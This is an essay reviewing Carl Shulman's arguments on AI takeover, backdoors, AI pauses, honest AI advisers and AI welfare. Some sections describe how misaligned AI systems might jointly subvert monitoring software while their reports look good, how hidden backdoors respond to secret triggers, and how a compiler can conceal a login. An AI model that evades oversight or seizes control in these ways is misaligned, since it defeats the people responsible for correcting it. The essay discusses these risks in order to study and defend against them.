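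A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of society against people's will. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other humans to keep the AI in check. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves.

### How likely is an AI takeover?

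Shulman argues that the danger of an AI takeover should be taken seriously. People use software to monitor and correct AI, and they will increasingly rely on AI to write and protect that software. If many AI systems came out of training with the aim of escaping control, they might work together to subvert this supervision. Reports on the AI systems would still look good, and governments afraid of their rivals would go on building automated industry and armies. The machines might then take over simply by ignoring an order.

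AI could also act sooner, by bargaining with governments or threatening them. Shulman compares this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local allies made up most of the invading force and later lost their independence.

In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he hoped to have 40 or 50 years to prepare. His estimate leaves out futures in which people freely decide to share power with AI. It is a personal judgement and does not come from a model, so the difference between 20% and 25% means little.

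His estimate is much more hopeful than that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thinks AI smarter than people would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky had told Patel that people struggle to judge which alignment researchers are right, so it is hard to see how they could check alignment research done by AI.

Shulman thinks people could check a good deal by looking at the results of particular experiments, without having to judge whole theories of alignment. Researchers might ask a model to suggest situations in which it would lie or break a rule, test its suggestions, and reward it for the ones that worked. A secretly hostile model would then have to help expose itself or accept a lower score, a handicap that Shulman says no human conspiracy has ever faced.

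He also hopes that dangerous motives will develop late, if they develop at all. AI developers start with weak systems that know little about their own situation, and they can select against dishonesty far more deliberately than evolution did in humans. Models that are still trustworthy could help align their successors.

Patel objected that punishing a model whenever a lie detector goes off might only teach it to lie better. Shulman replied that polygraphs measure physical signs that people can learn to control, whereas researchers are trying to detect deception inside the network. He added that they would keep inventing new tests. This answers the comparison with polygraphs, but it depends on the tests improving as fast as the models. Shulman expects some of the hardest work to fall in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when researchers would have very little time.

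### Whom will a model obey?

Allies who rely on a treaty, opposition parties who fear a coup and people who fear AI takeover all need to know whom a model will obey in a crisis. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to this, because it is hard to stage a civil war or a coup convincingly enough to fool a capable model.

Backdoors make the problem worse. A backdoor is a hidden disposition that someone with access to a model has placed in it. The model behaves normally until a special signal triggers the disposition. Testers can't try every possible signal, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word sequences. They also can't reliably find the disposition by examining the model's internal numbers.

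Ordinary software has a similar weakness. Shulman says Russia or China could search Windows for deliberate flaws but could never be sure of finding them all. He suggests giving a suspect model extra training to weaken any hidden habits, or letting several models vote on each decision. He also mentions an early experiment in which the AI safety group Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs with backdoors, then tested ways of getting correct programs without letting the backdoors through. The methods helped but did not catch every backdoor.

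If nobody can confirm that a finished model has no backdoors, rival parties could build one together. Inspectors from each side would check the code and training data as they were added, which may be easier than finding a backdoor afterwards. But people have hidden deliberate flaws in open-source programs that anyone could read. Patel brought up Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, who showed how to give himself a secret login to it. His method worked through the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so the source code could look clean. Inspectors would therefore have to check tools such as the compiler as well as the code and data.

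If joint construction fails, Shulman's fallback is for each party to train its own copy from the same simple instructions, so that none has to trust a model someone else made. But several governments would then have AI that could help them make weapons of mass destruction, and each could retrain its copy to ignore the common rules. The leading country might also refuse to share its AI technology, because it would be one of its main sources of bargaining power.

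Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Shulman had already warned on 80,000 Hours that a contractor might one day use a code word to turn the US military's AI against it. The dispute involves a version of this problem. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the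 company's speech.

Shulman's reasoning supports part of each side's case. He thinks a military should be wary of a supplier that can change how its AI behaves, but he also wants military AI to refuse some orders. If the government won't accept limits from a supplier, those limits will have to come from legislation or the courts. Asking openly for limits is very different from hiding a backdoor, even if both depend on the supplier's power over its models.

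### When to slow down

Treaties and audits take time to set up, and pausing AI development is one way to get more time. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Shulman didn't sign it, though he supported a later statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

His main objection was to the timing. Extra months would be most valuable once AI was automating its own research. If people had only two months to make very powerful AI safe, six more would quadruple their time, whereas adding six months to ten years would increase it by only 5%. Political support for a pause would probably also be greater by then, because everyone could see what AI could do.

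Shulman thought an early voluntary pause could make things worse. If only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain on them, and the same would be true of countries. A closer race would leave whoever was in front with less time to be careful later. The letter also did not ask for a pause in building chip factories or data centres.

Shulman most wanted an international agreement to control the pace of AI development when AI is close to fully automating AI research. Failing that, he preferred a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. He saw a close race between companies as the worst case. In the meantime, he favoured politically easier measures, such as alignment research and the 2023 US executive order that required developers to report on the training of powerful models. President Trump revoked that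 order in January 2025.

The best reply is Grace's *AI pause* (2026), which argues that governments can't stop AI development at the exact moment they choose, so it would keep getting more dangerous while they tried. Grace also rejects the idea that a pause uses up a fixed stock of goodwill, because a first pause would create the mechanisms for another and show people who feel powerless that their institutions can control technology. Companies will have even more to lose from stopping once AI can do most jobs, which strengthens her case.

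Some readers of her post had doubts. One commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a later one. Another pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have left people less willing to accept restrictions a second time.

Much of the disagreement depends on who would pause. A company or country that pauses alone gives up some of its lead, so it makes sense to save a pause for when it matters most. If every leading developer pauses, none has to fall behind, and Shulman said he might support a binding agreement among the great powers. Grace's argument is strongest for this kind of joint pause, because such agreements take years to negotiate. Shulman similarly says governments would have to prepare years in advance to track advanced chips.

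His case for waiting has also weakened. He made it around the end of 2023, when he thought the critical period was still some way off. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic has probably already reached the speedup he expected near the start of an intelligence explosion. By his own reasoning, binding limits are now worth much more than they were then.

AI companies have started to discuss limits too. A protest organiser who commented on *AI pause* reports that Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other labs verifiably did the same. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). The plan resembles Shulman's preferred approach because its limits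 would depend on how capable AI had become. But the deal would not bind a company that stayed out, which could catch up while the others waited.

The labs would also need a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, offered to collaborate but warned that labs could easily game the measure. A perplexity score also wouldn't indicate whom a model would obey.

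## AI as a trusted adviser and as a being with interests

To rely on an AI's advice, people need to know what it really believes, and to treat it decently, they need to know what it wants, if it wants anything. Asking the AI doesn't settle either question, because developers train models to give particular kinds of answers. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that chatbots would deny having political opinions on one topic and then offer an opinion on the next. They were also trained to deny having feelings, so the denials reveal little.

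### Training an honest adviser

Suppose an official asks a chatbot how to regulate the company that made it, and it recommends rules that suit the company. The advice might be right, but the official has little reason to trust it. Shulman would start with questions whose answers eventually become known. Developers can take a model trained on text up to 2021, ask it what happened in 2022, and reward accurate forecasts. About three years ago, he said early models weren't very good at this, but models have improved a lot since then.

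A model can get plenty of practice forecasting small events. What happens to one worker next year is mostly independent of what happens to another, so a million careers supply nearly a million separate training examples. Large events are harder to practice on because there is only one history. If developers train a model on whether a recession came in 2008, they also teach it something about unemployment and health that year, so its forecasts of those are no longer a fair test.

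Under a standard statistical formula, n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of c measure a model's accuracy about as well as n/(1 + (n−1)c) independent forecasts. A million forecasts with an average error correlation of only 0.01 are therefore about as informative as 100 independent ones. For this reason, Shulman expects models to learn their basic skills from other data, and would use major historical events mainly to check the result.

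Many questions in ethics and politics never get a clear answer. For these, Shulman would have the AI follow rules of reasoning that have worked on questions with known answers. One rule is to ask whether an argument would still seem good if it helped the other political side. Another, from science, is to register a hypothesis before seeing the data. Shulman says that perhaps half of the results in prestigious journals replicate, and that studies accepted for publication before their results were known replicate much more often.

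Shulman wants the list of rules to be short, so that nobody can slip their preferred answers into it. Developers would then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If even a very capable AI failed to do this, human propagandists would struggle too. As a further check, developers could test whether an AI given only the data available in 1900 can predict quantum mechanics.

This plan should work best on disputes that are partly factual, as many moral disputes are. Shulman points out that opponents of women's rights relied on false claims about how society would suffer. But a rule that improves forecasts might still mislead people about what is good, and no later event would reveal the mistake.

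Voters can't check any of this themselves. Shulman suggests that rival parties each train a model for accuracy, then examine its internal workings to find which claims it represents as true. If the results match, a voter only has to trust experts on her own side. He compares this with geology, where scientists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), which Shulman wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls such links between voters and experts "human trust-chains".

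Agreement between models would be weaker evidence if both parties had trained them on the same flawed text. A country far behind in AI might also be unable to build a model worth comparing. Shulman suggests that its weaker model could cross-examine the stronger one, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. This might help even if the stronger model had a backdoor.

### The COVID-19 example

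Shulman's longest example on 80,000 Hours is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. Scientists already knew that a coronavirus might cause the next pandemic. If a disaster on that scale has a 1% chance each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, which is about the most he suggests spending on prevention. Spending that much makes sense only if it would prevent most of the damage. Shulman thinks it probably would have, partly by paying for monitoring that could have identified the virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

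Local officials there may have wanted to play down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have told them that reporting it was best for the country, and they could have pointed to that advice if anyone blamed them. This would have worked only if their superiors had trusted the same adviser and hadn't punished people for bad news.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own COVID test and kept others from testing. An AI adviser could have told the president what the delay would cost, including in votes. It could also have argued for spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, which paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished. Politicians feared embarrassment if they bought a vaccine that failed. If everyone had known that a trusted AI recommended the purchase, refusing would have been the bigger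 political risk.

Shulman thinks challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, could have brought vaccines forward by months. An AI adviser might have foreseen the obstacles, such as arguments about which version of the virus to use and committees that stopped work for the weekend. Later, an AI built by conservatives could have warned them that opposition to vaccines was killing conservative voters.

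This looks easier in hindsight than it would have been, since nobody knew in early 2020 which vaccines would work. But Shulman notes that the people who understood vaccines best were the most likely to think one could arrive quickly. Trusted advice could have helped most where specialists already knew more than the people in charge.

Wiblin objected that politics is about power as well as facts. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and his opponents, who were less keen, might have asked their own AI how to delay it. Shulman replied that sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong people. He thinks it would make an enormous difference if even 5% of voters used honest AI to work out who was responsible. If all of them switched sides, the margin between two parties would move by ten points. Leaders also need good results to stay in power, so they would gain from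 accurate advice even if much of the public ignored it.

Wiblin also doubted that people would accept unwelcome answers, however good the AI's record. Shulman thinks enough of them would. Science spread because it visibly worked, even where powerful groups disliked its findings. Partisan news outlets rarely invent sources, because readers can easily catch them doing it.

Experiments on persuasion give Shulman some support. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. But dishonest developers can also exploit AI's ability to change people's minds. In a larger experiment, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods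 that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Flattery and loyalty tests

AI could also cause value lock-in, in which beliefs or values become so fixed that later evidence or reflection cannot change them. Few people would pay for a service that openly lied to them, but many like news that flatters their side, and Shulman worries that they would ask an AI to help them keep their faith or their politics. The AI might shape what they read and whom they talked to, and discourage them from wondering how it had been set up. AI also makes propaganda easier to produce. Hardly any scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but AI could produce unlimited polished arguments for it.

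Governments could do more damage. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to lead the Soviet Union while thinking much of its system was terrible, and he was unwilling to hold the country together by force. A regime that used AI to measure and increase its officials' loyalty might never promote someone like him. It might also end up with leaders who had lost touch with reality. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AIs weaken faith, switching to ones that strengthen it, and becoming more extreme themselves.

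When Wiblin asked how to prevent this, Shulman suggested that companies refuse such regimes access to their best models, though this won't help if equally good ones are free to download. Research on these effects might at least show rulers the danger of deluding themselves. Bostrom and Shulman add that partisans who believe they are right have a reason to support honest AI now, before anyone knows whose views it will contradict.

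Shulman's best guess is that honesty wins by a wide margin and people largely converge on the truth about factual questions. This is plausible where the press is free and AI companies compete, because rivals can expose each other's falsehoods, but much less plausible in a dictatorship that decides which AI its people may use.

### What a model might want

People can use later events to check whether a forecast was honest and accurate, but they have no such test for whether a model is suffering or has moral status (whether its interests count for their own sake).

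Shulman compares a chatbot's character to a role in a play. When ChatGPT plays Darth Vader, any concern should be for the actor, meaning the underlying model, rather than for Darth Vader. The model's aims might be nothing like the character's, and it might care only about predicting the next word. A model's request for freedom is therefore weak evidence of what it wants or feels. Google's LaMDA persuaded an engineer, Blake Lemoine, that it was sentient and wanted to be free, but people who prompted it differently got different answers.

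Shulman would become very uncomfortable once an AI could live Wiblin's life, seeing Wiblin's friends, recording his podcast and apparently sharing his emotions and goals. He expects AI to be able to do this at about the time it automates AI research.

Some philosophers would remain unconvinced. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in fluent Chinese by following a rulebook. The man understands none of his answers, and Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. If the same is true of feelings, even a perfect imitation of Wiblin might have no experiences to protect. Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that consciousness depends on the right kind of computation, which silicon could perform as well as neurons, but their paper is a list of propositions and offers little argument for this one.

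Shulman says that it would be wrong to force beings to work, or to create beings that deeply regret existing, whatever people conclude about consciousness. This view is persuasive if preferences matter in themselves, but someone who thinks only experience matters will still want to know first whether those beings are conscious.

Shulman is especially critical of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how a physical system's parts are connected. He says the theory implies that some simple systems with no psychology could be far more conscious than all of humanity, and that a mind just like a human's could have almost no consciousness if it ran on an ordinary computer. A sadist could use the theory to excuse tormenting such a mind. These implications don't refute the theory, since its supporters may accept them, but they are a good reason not to rely on it alone when deciding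 how people may treat AI.

### Minimum standards, and what people have done so far

At a minimum, Shulman thinks people should not force AIs to work, or make AIs that wish they were dead or had never been created. He would ask whether a human-like mind would be content with the same treatment, allowing for the differences in its situation. Bostrom and Shulman also want large AI companies to appoint someone to represent AI interests. They want companies to store advanced models so that people could later revive them and improve their lives, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running a model on this.

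A rule against even the smallest chance of wronging an AI would end AI research as it exists, because companies constantly start and delete copies of models. Shulman would put more effort into understanding what happens inside models, with researchers who don't work for the companies selling them. He also wants companies to say what evidence would change their minds about whether AI has feelings.

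Anthropic has taken some small steps. In August 2025 it let certain Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, in case the models have welfare. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This promise is close to the storage proposal, although Bostrom and Shulman would ideally also keep the final state of every running copy.

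Lawmakers have shown less sympathy. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* finds that legal systems generally don't protect AI, and that even a sentient AI probably wouldn't qualify for protection. It cites a survey of more than 500 American law professors in which just over 6% sided with some AI systems.

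The public may be more willing to help. Shulman recalled a poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in which 84% of people said that AIs should be subservient to humans and "75% or so" said that nobody should torture them. His first figure is about right, since 80% agreed in one wave of the institute's survey. The nearest comparison for the second is the 71% who agreed in 2023 with a milder statement, that sentient AIs deserve respect. Only 38% that year supported legal rights for them.

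Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found that Americans felt more threatened by AI than in 2021. They suggest that fear of AI might reduce concern for its welfare, though the decline in concern they saw was not statistically significant. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) urges caution with these figures because the same institute's similar survey on factory farming failed to replicate. Shulman worries instead about enforcement, since most people oppose torturing animals but the police put very little effort into preventing it.

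### Minds built to enjoy serving

One apparent solution is to build AIs that love their work, like the machine doctor Wiblin imagined that can't wait to help its patients. Shulman replied that developers might create many unhappy minds before they learned how to make a happy one, or might make one that only pretended to be happy. Some customers would also want an AI that could really suffer, either because they were sadists or because they wanted a friend who felt sad when things went badly for them.

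The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tests the idea with a story called "Passion of the Sun Probe". Engineers build an AI to fly into the sun and collect data, and design it to think the mission is well worth dying for. Schwitzgebel feels torn about the probe, though a human astronaut who made the same choice might seem heroic. He thinks that anyone who creates an intelligent being should make it value its own survival and dignity.

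Another philosopher, Steve Petersen, thinks it can be acceptable to create AIs that want to do what their makers intended. One example in their debate is a sheepdog that loves herding. Keeping the dog from herding would be cruel, so any objection must be to breeding a dog that needs to herd. Shulman suspects that Schwitzgebel relies too much on human nature. People fear death and seek status because of how they evolved, whereas an AI with a recent backup might lose only a few moments of memory if its body burned up.

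Still, Shulman doesn't think a mind's consent makes everything acceptable. A company could build an AI that seeks out painful experiences while other parts of its mind desperately want them to stop. It could also give its AIs wages and votes, but design them to hand back every dollar and vote as the company wishes. Those rights wouldn't benefit the AIs, and the company could gain political power by making more copies of them.

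In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask whether designing a mind's preferences is worse than genetically engineering a child's. They see two differences. An AI has no natural default preferences, so its makers have to choose some, and it need not have a suppressed self that resents the choice. Having to choose doesn't entitle the makers to choose whatever is most convenient for themselves.

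### Why an equal income would fail

Shulman thinks people would soon starve if AIs received the same basic income as they did, even though equal payments may seem fair if AIs have moral status. A fund that pays out $1 quadrillion a year could give $100,000 to each of 10 billion humans. If it also had to pay 10 billion AIs, everyone would get $50,000. If the AIs then spent their income on making copies and doubled their number seven times, each payment would fall to about $775. After 14 doublings it would be about $6, which might be enough for a small AI but not for a human. Restraint by some AIs wouldn't help for long, because those that spent the most on copying would make up a growing share of the population.

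Dividing the money by need could be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that the amount needed to keep a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

Shulman would instead give existing humans pensions or a permanent endowment that no later government could tax away. He would also have people create AIs that willingly support this arrangement and want it to last. The arrangement would have to be extremely stable, because an AI running a million times faster than a human brain would experience a million years in one calendar year.

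Shulman and Bostrom also defend limits on copying AIs. They argue that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would restrict that too. Parents might have to set aside money for each child first. If people could clone themselves before an election, the clones might have to share one vote. These comparisons help readers consider whether humans would accept the same rules.

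Humans and AIs might not have to give up much to live together. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that get far more welfare from them than people do, and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans would still be extremely rich, since 0.01% of the solar energy available beyond Earth is about 200,000 times what reaches the planet.

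*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the paper confuses AIs' collective claims with their individual ones. A trillion AIs might together have a stronger claim than one human even if no single AI does. This is a fair criticism of the paper's terminology, but the basic income problem requires only large numbers of AIs. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes the later paper more broadly, as too conservative and too ready to treat AIs like people. In a reply to that post, someone writing as a coauthor of the paper calls the paper "the wreckage of an abandoned book project".

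Wiblin wondered whether human neglect of AI interests and AI takeover were mirror images. Shulman doubted it, because AIs that seized power could mistreat other AIs. They might build mining robots that suffered whenever they missed a speck of dust, if suffering made the robots work better. He thinks whoever decides which minds to create, whether human or AI, should consider many different values and everyone the decision will affect.
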